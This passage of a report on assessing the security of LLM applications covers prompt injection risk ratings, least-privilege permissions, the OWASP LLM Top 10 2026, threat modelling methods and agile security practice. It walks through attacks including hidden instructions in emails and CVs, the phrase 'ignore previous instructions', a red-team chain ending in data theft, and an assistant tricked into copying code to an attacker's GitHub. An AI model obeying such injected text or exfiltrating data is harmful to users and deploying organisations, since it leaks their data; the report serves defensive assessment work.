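An average success rate can also hide the most serious risk. CAISI measured five harmful tasks separately, from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt at each attack and 80% after 25. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often than sending a harmless email but would do far more damage. Running a malicious script was both easy to induce and very harmful. CAISI recommends examining each task individually, which for the insurer would mean separate entries for leaking a record, paying a false refund and sending an offensive reply.

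For most systems that process text from strangers, it would be more useful to rate the likelihood of an attack by whether anybody has a reason to attack and can get text to the model. If so, the assessor should assume an attack will eventually succeed and concentrate on its impact.

Patch deadlines are also a poor fit for prompt injection. When somebody finds a flaw in ordinary software, the developer or supplier writes a fix, the organisation sets a deadline according to severity, and the security team closes the entry in its register once the fix is in place. Prompt injection has no such fix. A team under pressure to meet the deadline may block only the phrase that the tester used, such as "ignore previous instructions", and mark the weakness as resolved. David C advises against relying on this approach because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. If the team leaves the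 entry open instead, it becomes permanently overdue, and staff may learn to ignore it.

A one-off penetration test, in which specialists attack a system for a few days before release, has similar limits. AWS uses penetration tests to confirm that a team has done enough about the threats in its threat model. This works well for a flaw like SQL injection, which has a definite fix that testers can check. For prompt injection, a clean report means only that a few people failed to break one version of the model in a few days. The experiment that Zorz describes shows how much effort matters. On a hardened agent, ready-made attacks succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average, but attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries broke through in up to 10% of the tasks already known to be weak.

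Penetration tests are still worth doing, particularly when they find something. But the test report should state how many attempts the testers made, how many techniques they used and what the attacks achieved. Without those details, the person who signs off the system can't tell an assistant that resists attacks from one that the testers barely tested.

### What could an attacker do with the model's permissions?

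If nobody can promise that a model will ignore hidden instructions, asking whether the team has fixed prompt injection gets a misleading answer. Reviewers would do better to ask what an attacker could do with complete control of the model, which they can answer by checking which tools and data the application gives the model.

David C quotes a rule from a discussion between two developers on X: when an LLM processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The insurer would not let a stranger look up policies, so a model handling a stranger's email should not be able to either. The identity check that would have stopped the insurer's leak follows the same rule by giving the model only the record of the customer who wrote. If the prompt also contains a repair estimate from a garage, the model should have only the privileges that the customer and the garage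 share.

In recruitment, applicants can submit a CV and check the progress of their own application. Under the rule, the model should therefore be unable to open other candidates' files, send emails or invite anybody to an interview while it is processing a CV. It should also score each CV separately, because otherwise an instruction in one CV could lower the scores of the others.

The rule doesn't protect the score itself, because the score has to depend on the contents of the CV, which the applicant controls. Strictly, the employer should trust the score no more than it trusts the applicant's own claims. Recruiters could use it to decide which CVs to read first, but they should look at the visible CV before they invite or reject anyone. Even then, if they have time to read only the top 50, a cheat may take an honest candidate's place.

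Limits on permissions help reviewers because ordinary code can enforce them and testers can check them with a clear pass or fail. Instead of trying to fool the model, a tester can take its place, send the tools a request for another customer's record, and see whether the code refuses. It should refuse every time, however often prompt injection succeeds against the model. A new version of the model doesn't invalidate the result, although a new tool or a change in permissions would.

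Refused requests are also useful evidence of an attack. David C recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and tool use, because attackers will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may reveal them. If the insurer's assistant requests ten records it isn't authorised to see, somebody should investigate the emails it has just processed. Logging is less helpful against an attacker who has practised on another system, and it would not help with the CV, where the model makes no unusual requests.

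Tighter permissions have the drawback that the IBM developers complained about, and they would leave some products with little value. For these cases, David C advises that if a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for an LLM.

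## Do assessors look for the risks that cause incidents?

Assessors probably look for some of the risks that cause incidents and underrate others, judging by a comparison of expert votes with thousands of incident records. The team behind the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which many reviewers use as a checklist, published the comparison in August 2026. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security.

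### Why reviewers use the list

The Top 10 describes ten risks to applications built on language models, with example attacks and safeguards for each. The first edition appeared in 2023, and the second, known as the 2025 edition, in November 2024. The third, the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, is dated 3 August 2026.

The list is voluntary, but Respan (2026), which sells red teaming software, points out that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's guidance as a baseline. The new edition also matches its risks to nine other security frameworks, so a compliance team can connect them to the rules it already works with. For a reviewer who knows little about language models, the greatest benefit is that prompt injection comes first.

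| 2026 rank | Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches people who should not have it | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The system has more tools, permissions or independence than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or piece of software from outside is unsafe | 3 |
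| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data or the model to change its behaviour | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Requests run up huge costs or make the service unavailable | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | People or software act on false output | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract the developer's instructions or other hidden text | 7 (as "system prompt leakage") |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the search system that finds documents for the model | 8 |
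| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 |

LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition but now means unbounded consumption, because item numbers follow the ranking. An assessor who checks an old risk register against the new list could look for the wrong problem. Respan advises recording the edition used.

The list also covers only part of what an agent can do wrong. It treats the model as one component of an application, and OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025. The insurer's email assistant looks up records and sends replies by itself, so its assessors would need both lists.

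### The vote and the incident records

Hundreds of practitioners voted on which risks matter most, as they had for earlier editions. This time the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort the incidents into categories, and 6,639 of them, or 86%, had enough detail to be sorted. The vote made up three-quarters of the final ranking and the incident data one-quarter. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project leaders did not want one noisy year of data to override practitioners' judgement.

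Votes and incident records matched most closely on sensitive information disclosure, which stayed second, and excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. This match is encouraging, but the two sources are not independent, because practitioners hear about public incidents, which probably influence their votes.

The vote and the incident records differed most on misinformation. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the records, so it rose only from ninth to seventh. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes a developer's assistant that reports a nonexistent critical vulnerability. An engineer might spend three hours investigating it. If the assistant could also change the live system, it might damage working software while trying to fix a flaw that isn't there.

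Security assessors may underrate misinformation because they are trained to think about attackers, and false answers can occur without one. Suppose the insurer's assistant misreads a payment record and refunds a premium that the customer never paid. The company loses as much as if the customer had triggered the refund with an instruction hidden in an email. Code that checks the payment history would prevent both losses, but a team that considers only attacks might not apply it to refunds that its own staff request.

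Prompt injection produced the opposite result. Voters ranked it first, but it would have missed the top ten on incident numbers alone, so its first place reflects what practitioners fear rather than what the databases contain. The weighting does not fully explain how it stayed at the top. If the project had taken a weighted average of ranks, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and a risk that came second in both the vote and the data would have overtaken it with a score of 2. The project therefore probably combined something other than ranks, such as voting scores in which prompt injection had a large lead.

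Improper output handling fell furthest, from fifth to tenth, even though OWASP widened its definition to include programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output. An attacker can get the model to add an image to its reply, with a customer's details hidden in the image's web address. When the reader's email program loads the image, it sends those details to the attacker's server. Advait Patel, who created a security tool for OWASP, told ReversingLabs that the item fell because the others had become more urgent, not because output handling had become safe. A team whose product displays model output on web pages may have good reason to rank improper output handling first.

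### Why prompt injection is rare in the records

OWASP attributes the low number of recorded prompt injections to a "defense effect". Teams work hard to block these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database, and the public count understates the risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* and Invicti both accept this explanation.

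Strong defences are a plausible explanation for the low count of prompt injection incidents, but the data cannot confirm it. Companies have also worked hard for decades to prevent leaks of confidential data, yet those leaks are common in the records. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, strong defences are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The count would also be low if criminals rarely tried prompt injection.

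Successful attacks may also go unreported because companies don't detect them. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, most successful attacks left no sign in the agent's reply.

Incident records may also describe the damage without the cause. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP arranges its ten risks in three layers. Prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning risks are entry points for an attack. Excessive agency and three other weaknesses help the attack spread. Sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation are the resulting harms.

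If the insurer's assistant sent someone another policyholder's details, the incident might be recorded only as a disclosure of personal data. A classifier would label it sensitive information disclosure, and could identify prompt injection only if someone had traced the leak to the email and published the finding. This would help explain why disclosure and misinformation were so common. It is a weaker explanation for unbounded consumption, which rose mainly because of practitioners' votes, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026).

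The choice of databases also affects which incidents are counted. Public vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in software that many organisations use, so a mistake in one insurer's own assistant would rarely appear there. A database of AI harms depends on somebody noticing the harm and making it public, and a false answer is much easier to notice than an instruction hidden in white text. Collecting more records from the same sources would not correct either bias.

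Classifying the records also introduces errors. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that the LLMs it uses to classify incidents sometimes invent details and tend to score within a narrow range. OWASP's classifiers may have different weaknesses, but a record with two plausible causes would be hard for any of them, or for a person, to classify.

Even a perfect count of incidents would not give the probability of one, because nobody knows how many systems could have had one. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) covers another OWASP report, on agents, in which coding agents account for most of the new attack data. Coding agents also make up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks. They may be unusually dangerous, or there may be more of them to attack. The article also gives prompt injection a much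 larger role than the Top 10's incident data does. An assessor who read only one of these two OWASP documents could misjudge how often prompt injection causes harm.

New reporting rules will improve only some of this evidence. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. But the Act governs products, not how an organisation deploys an agent, as Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*. A manufacturer would have to report an exploited flaw in its email software, but the insurer would not have to report under this Act that it had given its own assistant access to every customer's record.

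The records are therefore good evidence that a risk is real but weak evidence that it is small. Assessors should take misinformation more seriously because it ranks high, but they should not drop prompt injection just because it ranks low, especially since the tests of current models show that it still works.

### New attacks or ordinary failures?

The comparison cannot show whether generative AI projects are at greater risk from new attacks or from ordinary security failures, because many of the ten categories include both. For example, a disclosure can result from a hidden instruction or a missing password check.

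People who emphasise new attacks point to prompt injection, for which, as David C argued, ordinary security practice has no complete remedy.

Ordinary security failures matter, the argument goes, because attackers need permissions before they can do much damage. IBM's finding that most organisations with AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls supports this view. Wilson argues that the hardest problems now lie outside the model. Constantin reports that Wilson's proposed controls include read-only tools, limits that match the user's own permissions, a checkpoint between the model and other systems, and human approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Most of these are standard security measures. Wilson has expertise in the subject but also a commercial interest, as an executive at the security company Exabeam.

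*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team had carried out by October 2024. It concludes that LLMs amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones, and that many discussions of generative AI security overlook the existing ones.

One of their examples combines a conventional security weakness with a property of language models. Researchers found that someone who intercepted encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot could reconstruct much of the text. Chatbots often send a reply one token at a time, and encryption hides the contents of each piece but not necessarily its length. The eavesdropper could infer the words from the sequence of lengths. The model had no flaw, and the remedy was to transmit the data more securely. But the leak existed only because the model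 produced its reply token by token, so a reviewer would have needed to know something about both encryption and language models to find it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that simple techniques often work as well as sophisticated ones. Academic researchers have developed attacks that calculate which changes to an input will fool a model, but these usually need full access to the model and a lot of computing power. Real attackers tend to use easier methods. In an earlier study of 100 phishing pages that seemed to have evaded a machine learning filter, attackers had used tricks such as cropping the page or stretching a company's logo. An assessor who spends the available time on the most sophisticated attacks will probably neglect the most likely ones.

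The paper does not count the team's new and ordinary findings separately, so it cannot show which are more common. It covers one company's products, and the models are now old. Four of its five detailed case studies concern harmful or biased behaviour, such as how a chatbot responds to a distressed user. The fifth concerns a conventional security flaw in an application that processes video.

### An attack in three steps

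Microsoft's own account of another operation, published by Bullwinkel and colleagues in January 2025, shows how new and ordinary weaknesses combine. Microsoft's red team carried out the attack, so the case establishes that it was possible but not that anyone outside the company had used it. The team wrote all of the malicious prompts by hand.

The testers first prompted the model in languages for which it had little training data. Models are often easier to fool in such languages, and these prompts revealed the names of Python functions inside the system. The testers then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. They ran the script and extracted private user data.

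| Step | What an ordinary review would check | Would it catch the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| The model reveals internal functions | Whether outsiders can open the source code or its documentation | Probably not, because the model reveals the names in conversation |
| Hidden text makes the model write a script | Whether the developers' own code contains known flaws | No, because the script does not exist until the attack |
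| The script runs and private data leaves | Whether untrusted code can reach private data or send it out | Yes, if the reviewer treats the model's script as untrusted |

Security teams have long dealt with the problem in the last step by running strangers' code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to private files or outside networks. If the product had worked this way, the testers could still have fooled the model, but the script would have had nothing to steal. A reviewer might not ask for a sandbox, though, because the data flow diagram would show the script coming from the company's own system. The only unfamiliar fact the reviewer needs to know is that a stranger's text can determine what code the model writes.

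Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend making that assumption for all output that follows untrusted input, and assuming that the model will reveal any private information in that input.

An ordinary review could have caught every step of the attack on the video application. The application used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for processing video. An attacker could upload a playlist file, which lists the addresses where the parts of a video are stored. If the file listed an address inside the company's network, FFmpeg would try to open it, giving the attacker indirect access to a place they could not reach themselves. This flaw is called server-side request forgery. An inventory of software versions would have shown that FFmpeg was outdated, and a penetration tester would have known how to test for the flaw. The team updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network, which required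 no knowledge of AI.

Testers who only typed prompts into this application would probably have missed the flaw, however many they tried. A team that spends its whole security budget on prompt injection can leave open old weaknesses that criminals already know how to exploit.

In March 2026, attackers exploited an ordinary software weakness when they put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to language models. People downloaded the malicious version nearly 47,000 times in the three hours it was on PyPI, the main public site for Python software, according to Help Net Security. An assessor who had approved LiteLLM a month earlier would have approved a safe version. A scan for known vulnerabilities might also have missed the backdoor, since nobody had reported it yet. Pinning the version in advance and delaying automatic updates would have been safer, and an ordinary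 review can require both. OWASP classes this as a supply chain risk, which fell from third to fourth on its list in 2026.

### What assessors should do with the list

OWASP's main advice in the 2026 edition is to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and design the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. David C's advice on permissions follows the same principle.

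Larry Maccherone, the founder of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs he was worried that organisations would respond by adding more gates and approval steps. He argues that reviewers can inspect and approve ordinary software, but nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it varies slightly each time the agent runs. He would give agents enough freedom to find and repair their own security gaps, and focus on detecting failures quickly.

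Maccherone is right that a signature cannot guarantee how an agent will behave, but a limit enforced by code applies however the agent behaves. Fast detection is also useful, but by itself it would allow the first leak, and the insurer cannot take back a record once a stranger has it.

Neither approach depends much on whether a risk ranks third or tenth. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the harm a system could cause in its particular setting and working backwards to how an attacker could cause it. The same model might help one customer write fiction and another summarise patients' medical records, and the medical use is clearly more dangerous.

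For the insurer, assessors could start with the leak of a policyholder's record. The cause could be a hidden instruction, a flaw in the program that opens email attachments, a stolen database password, or the assistant misidentifying the customer who had written. OWASP's list is a useful reminder of the routes that involve the model, but a poor guide to how much attention each deserves, because the ranking averages over thousands of systems with different data, tools and users. Respan suggests matching each of the ten risks to a particular feature of the application and marking any that nobody tested as untested. Otherwise, the person who signs off the system could mistake an unchecked risk for one that the assessors had ruled out.

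## Do threat modelling methods made for generative AI close the gap?

Threat modelling methods made for generative AI close part of the gap. They lead a team to consider prompt injection and poisoned data, which ordinary reviews often miss. But in a July 2026 study, researchers tried three of these methods on a real company's system, and none flagged the possibility that the system had too much power to act. The methods are also little use to a team that has nobody to work through the threats they list.

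### What the newer methods add

The newer methods keep the ordinary routine of drawing the system, working through the drawing and choosing safeguards. Many start by adding detail to the drawing. An ordinary data flow diagram might have a single box labelled "LLM". *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis, treats the training data, the input, the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the development process as separate assets, and links them to 24 attack variants gathered from 45 publications. An assessor who sees training data on the diagram has to ask who could have altered it. The insurer with the email assistant would have to answer that only its supplier knows, and that unanswered question belongs in the risk register.

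Other methods redraw the trust boundaries. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), a healthcare case study, uses eight, including one for interaction with the LLM and one for the component that coordinates the system. This helps with the problem in the CV example, where the reviewer stopped worrying about the CV once it had passed the website's checks. If the model has its own boundary, the CV crosses a second boundary on its way into the prompt, and the reviewer has to consider the CV again.

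The newer methods also borrow catalogues of known attacks. The main one is ATLAS, which MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, bases on real attacks and on realistic demonstrations by AI red teams. ATLAS groups attack techniques, such as getting a model to leak data in its replies, by tactic, which is the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as getting in or taking data out. In April 2025, Jedrzejewski and colleagues counted 58 techniques, only six of them specific to LLMs. By August 2026 there were 101, plus 77 sub-techniques, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the security company Expel.

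*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month and has added a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. Monthly updates help an assessor who reads the website, but a checklist copied from ATLAS will soon be out of date. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) proposes solving this by turning the links between ATLAS's attacks and safeguards into rules that a computer can run, and regenerating the rules from each new version. A person still has to decide what counts as evidence for each safeguard, because ATLAS describes safeguards without referring to any particular technology.

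ATLAS also has alternatives. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI with a new index for attacks on agents, and is taking comments until 18 December. A small team could easily spend the first afternoon of its assessment choosing a catalogue.

### Three methods and how their developers tested them

The July 2026 study used AIaaS, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, and their developers had built them for quite different purposes.

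The AIaaS ("AI as a service") method comes from *Threat Modeling of AI-as-a-Service Framework* (2024), by security researchers at Ericsson, the telecoms company. They were analysing AI that future 6G mobile networks would offer to customers. The method sorts assets into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats and safeguards for each group. Its additions to STRIDE come mostly from adversarial machine learning, such as copying a model or working out whether a particular record was in its training data.

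*ADMIn* ("attacks on dataset, model and input"; Kumar, Mayo and Bahiss, 2024) starts with a standard diagram of how developers build AI software, from collecting the data to deploying the model, rather than a diagram of the finished system. Assessors delete the steps their project skipped, add any that are missing, and check each remaining step against a list of attacks. They can also match the attacks to STRIDE categories. For example, Kumar and colleagues class prompt injection as elevation of privilege.

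ADMIn was tried with the developers of two products, an app that identifies New Zealand's plants and animals from photos and a system that detects potholes. Both take only images, so prompt injection did not apply to either. The pothole case also shows how much the results depend on the participants' judgement. An attacker could in principle have intercepted data on its way to or from the model, but the developers trusted their cloud provider's security and ruled the threat out.

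ThreatFinderAI is the only one of the three with its own software. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-step process. Users first state what the system is for and which asset matters most. They then draw the system in an online editor with 72 symbols for things like training data and models. The software extracts the assets from the drawing and looks them up in catalogues from ATLAS, OWASP and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Users discard the threats that don't apply, choose from suggested safeguards and, if they want, estimate the cost of the remaining risk.

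The developers tested whether people without security expertise could use ThreatFinderAI. Four experts had already modelled the threats to a healthcare data platform and identified 44. Seven people with no cybersecurity knowledge then watched a video tutorial and used the tool to model the same platform. According to the experts, four of the seven identified every relevant threat, including a pharmacist who had struggled to pick out the platform's assets. The paper's summary overstates this result by reporting that participants identified all the threats. The seven rated the tool's usability at 62 out of 100 on average, with scores from 45 to 85.

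This is encouraging, but ThreatFinderAI's catalogue of 96 threats included all 44 that the experts had found, so participants only had to recognise the relevant ones in a list. Von der Assen and colleagues do not report how many less relevant threats the participants wrongly kept.

In a second test, a law firm considered having an LLM draft its objection letters. Because an adviser would check every letter, the firm chose the confidentiality of customer data as its main concern. The software then narrowed ten assets to four. The case files came from an outside service, so the analysis excluded them as not directly critical to the firm. But someone could hide an instruction to the model in such a file. The three remaining threats concerned leaks through the prompt, through the output and from the customer database, and none involved a hidden instruction. A choice made in the first step can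 therefore exclude an attack before anyone looks for it.

The firm's cost estimates also deserve caution. For lost customers, it estimated zero to five losses over ten years, at 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each. After 100,000 simulations, the software gave a pessimistic total of about 2.67 million francs. Five losses at the highest estimate would total only 2.5 million, so the simulation seems to have included more or larger losses than the estimates allowed. An executive who saw only the simulated total would have had no reason to doubt it.

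### Three methods on one system

For the July 2026 study, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues searched the research literature and narrowed 337 papers to eight. They wanted methods aimed at generative AI and backed by a case study. Only two qualified, so they relaxed the case study requirement to include a third.

They applied all three to the German company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They analysed only four of its ten processes, along with the data going in and out of them. These four use the LLM to help handle PDFs, emails, customer records and reports. They then matched each threat to a category in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list.

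| OWASP category (2025) | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Missed | Found | Found |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Found | Found | Found |
| Supply chain | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Data and model poisoning | Found | Found | Found |
| Improper output handling | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Excessive agency | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| System prompt leakage | Missed | Missed | Missed |
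| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unbounded consumption | Found | Found | Found |

AIaaS covered three of the nine applicable categories, and the other two methods covered four. Its failure on prompt injection is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. AIaaS includes evasion attacks, in which an attacker manipulates an input to change the model's behaviour, and a hidden instruction in an email does much the same. But the researchers assigned a category only when the match was clear, and a team that had never heard of prompt injection would probably not think of it from the word "evasion".

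"Found" is also a generous standard, because one matching threat was enough. With ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, the researchers marked prompt injection as a threat to all four processes, which is correct but doesn't help the team decide where to start. The result for unbounded consumption was more specific, as all three methods identified PDF processing and report generation, where an outsider could send large files that cost a lot to process.

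The five categories that all three methods missed mostly concern the application around the model, including where its components come from, what it can do and who relies on its answers. The newer methods add coverage of attacks on the model and its data, but a team using them could still approve an assistant with far too many permissions.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a test by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, that shows what such a team could overlook. Mandiant's testers attacked a company's internal AI assistant that managed code. They persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a password-like token for their own account on GitHub, a site for storing code. The company had approved GitHub as a destination, so the assistant copied sensitive code there. A threat model built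 with ADMIn might well have listed prompt injection, but it would have been more useful to find that the assistant could send the company's code to anybody's GitHub account, which ordinary code could have prevented.

The bill in the article's title came from an accounting agent that, without being attacked, got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive calls in under an hour. All three methods in the July study flagged unbounded consumption, but they treated it as an attack that overloads the system. A team might therefore respond by limiting what outsiders can send, which would not have stopped this agent. A spending cap would have stopped it and also limited an attack.

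The study's scope may explain some of the gaps. For example, the researchers left out the customer registration and dashboard processes, where improper output handling might have come up. They also had to judge which category each threat belonged in. A larger problem is that they didn't apply ordinary STRIDE to the same system, so the results show which of the new methods covered more, but not how much any of them improved on STRIDE. The study also covered only one email system at one company, which is weak evidence about, for example, an agent that writes and runs code.

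### What the development team thought

Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the three methods and rated each on seven criteria, such as whether it identified important threats and how much effort it would take. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on every criterion. ADMIn scored lower than the others on several, perhaps because a third of it concerns attacks on models and the company uses a supplier's model. All three did worst on threats that involve people's behaviour, such as trusting the model too much.

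The respondents considered prompt injection, data poisoning and information leaks the most valuable threats identified. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have caught leaks through cloud services by itself. The team learned something even from these basic findings, although the company was already running an LLM on emails from strangers.

When asked what would make them adopt such a method, the respondents named templates or checklists, short training sessions, a connection to the ticketing system where they track their work, and clear ownership. The last two concern what happens to a threat after someone has written it down, rather than the method itself.

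The ratings are first impressions, because the respondents did not apply the methods themselves. Their rating of ThreatFinderAI as low effort, for example, was a guess. The report they saw also showed how many OWASP categories each method had covered, which may have influenced their effectiveness scores.

### Getting a language model to write the threat model

ThreMoLIA goes further than ThreatFinderAI by having an LLM write the threat model. The software collects the data flow diagram, design documents and threat models from similar projects, and retrieves the parts that seem relevant. It gives these to the LLM with attack catalogues such as ATLAS, then checks the result. Jedrzejewski and colleagues want ThreMoLIA to repeat this whenever somebody adds a component, so that people have an up-to-date threat model to discuss at their next meeting. The researchers hope this will reduce the need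 for security experts.

In 2025, ThreMoLIA's developers had run only a brief trial with ChatGPT. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a proper test, which they ran with two Ericsson employees. They used two applications deliberately built with security flaws for training. AzureGoat is a cloud application with seven flaws in the test, and VulnBank is an imitation bank with 63, ten of them in its AI customer support. The test compared ThreMoLIA, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, with the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, which applies STRIDE to a diagram.

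| Tool | AzureGoat (of 7) | VulnBank (of 63) | Both (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool | 4 | 35 | 39 |
| ThreMoLIA, diagram only for VulnBank | 7 | 46 | 53 |
| ThreMoLIA, best result | 7 | 58 | 65 |

Microsoft's tool missed all ten AI flaws, while ThreMoLIA's best runs caught them all. This is the clearest evidence that a newer approach can find what a conventional one overlooks. However, the headline result of 65 against 39 exaggerates the difference because it merges two ThreMoLIA runs that had extra documentation. The fairer comparison is 53 against 39. More documentation did not always help, as ThreMoLIA covered 54 of the VulnBank flaws with some documentation and 52 with more.

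The researchers did not count false alarms because, they argue, a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, and ThreMoLIA uses an LLM to remove invented threats. Both points are reasonable, but a tool could still score well by listing hundreds of threats, and the researchers did not measure how long it took to read them. GPT-5 may also have learned about both applications in training. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, though a model might still recognise an application from its design.

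Independent tests have been less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti et al., 2025) compared 56 threat models from six LLM-based tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The tools did poorly overall, especially at finding the threats that experts had identified. The two studies' results may differ because they judged the tools against different standards. Flaws in a training application are mostly well-known types that appear many times in the text an LLM learned from, whereas an expert can notice a threat that arises from how one company works.

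Models have improved since then, but reliability is still a concern. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well models sort threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE types. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently enough to rely on. *ThreatForest* (2026) describes LLM agents that draw attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker could take towards a goal. The paper acknowledges that the agents can invent steps that don't apply to the system. Its scores come from a panel of LLMs, which may have the same blind spots as the LLMs that drew the trees.

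A human reviewer may not catch such mistakes. In a pilot for *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), participants had to decide which threats on a list were real. The two groups with an LLM's help correctly identified 8.1 and 9.4 threats on average, against 6.0 and 7.4 for the two groups without it. But the groups with help also accepted more false threats, 7.4 and 4.7 against 3.5 and 3.1. All 21 people with an LLM accepted its first answer, and only two of them had any hands-on security experience. The models are now old, so their error rate means little today. It is harder to dismiss the finding that inexperienced people readily accept the first answer, because these tools are meant to help them.

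### Better methods for a team with no time

These methods make threats easier to find, but they do much less to reduce the engineering effort of removing them, which was the obstacle the IBM developers mentioned most. If the insurer's team had used ThreatFinderAI, it would probably have learned about prompt injection in an afternoon, but building the identity check would have taken just as much work.

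A long list of threats can even make things worse, because a busy product owner may find it easier to postpone the whole list than to argue about each item. A team that has no time to deal with five threats will not deal with 50. ThreMoLIA could produce a new list after every change, but nobody has to read the list unless someone owns the risk.

Automatic updates might also miss the change that mattered most at the insurer, when the lead engineer let the assistant send replies without review. This changed permissions and what staff did, but the team might not have added a component or altered the diagram. ThreMoLIA could detect the change only if it appeared in a document or monitoring data. Even then, it might miss the resulting risk, excessive agency, which all three methods in the July study overlooked.

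The newer methods are most useful to a team that has some time and a risk owner but lacks expertise. The development team in the July study may be in that position, because its members recognised the importance of prompt injection as soon as they read about it. If a tool lets developers produce a decent first draft, scarce security specialists can spend their time on the parts that need judgement. Von der Assen and colleagues similarly say that their own tool's results need further analysis, for example by security experts.

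Such a team should still review the model's permissions separately, because the methods do not reliably prompt it to. A team without a risk owner should get one before it chooses a method, so that someone can act on the results. This advice rests more on reasoning than on evidence, because none of these studies followed a team long enough to see whether it fixed more of the threats it found.

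## How can security assessment fit into work done in sprints?

Security assessment can fit into sprints if a team assesses only what has changed, automates repeatable tests, and saves its specialists for changes that give an attacker more to gain. Microsoft developed a version of this approach for ordinary software in 2009. The approach is harder to apply to generative AI because people can change how a system behaves without changing its code.

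A company that releases a product every two or three years has time for a long security review before each release. Microsoft designed its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), an extensive set of security tasks for developers, for products like these, such as Windows and Office. Microsoft credits the SDL with cutting vulnerabilities in released software by more than 50%, but acknowledges that agile teams see it as heavyweight. Some agile teams release every week, and Microsoft's *Melding the Agile and SDL Worlds* says this leaves too little time to complete every task for every release.

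In a presentation for an OWASP conference, Coblentz (2010) pointed out that requirements and designs in agile projects keep changing, so a threat model soon becomes out of date. Teams may not know at the start how sensitive their data will be or which outside companies the system will connect to.

### Microsoft's agile lifecycle

Microsoft released an SDL for agile teams in November 2009, according to Dark Reading's *Product Watch* (2009). In Visual Studio Magazine's *Q&A* (2009), Microsoft's Bryan Sullivan explained that the company kept every requirement because removing any would have made the agile process less secure than the original. Microsoft changed how often teams had to do each task, and its *SDL-Agile Requirements* divides the tasks into three groups.

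| Group | How often | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Every-sprint | Every sprint, or the team cannot release | Model the threats to all new features, run code analysis tools |
| Bucket | One task from each of three buckets every sprint, with no task left for more than six months | Test how the program handles malformed files, review privacy, update the list of emergency contacts |
| One-time | Once per project, with a deadline of between one month and one year | Choose a security adviser, build a first threat model of the whole product |

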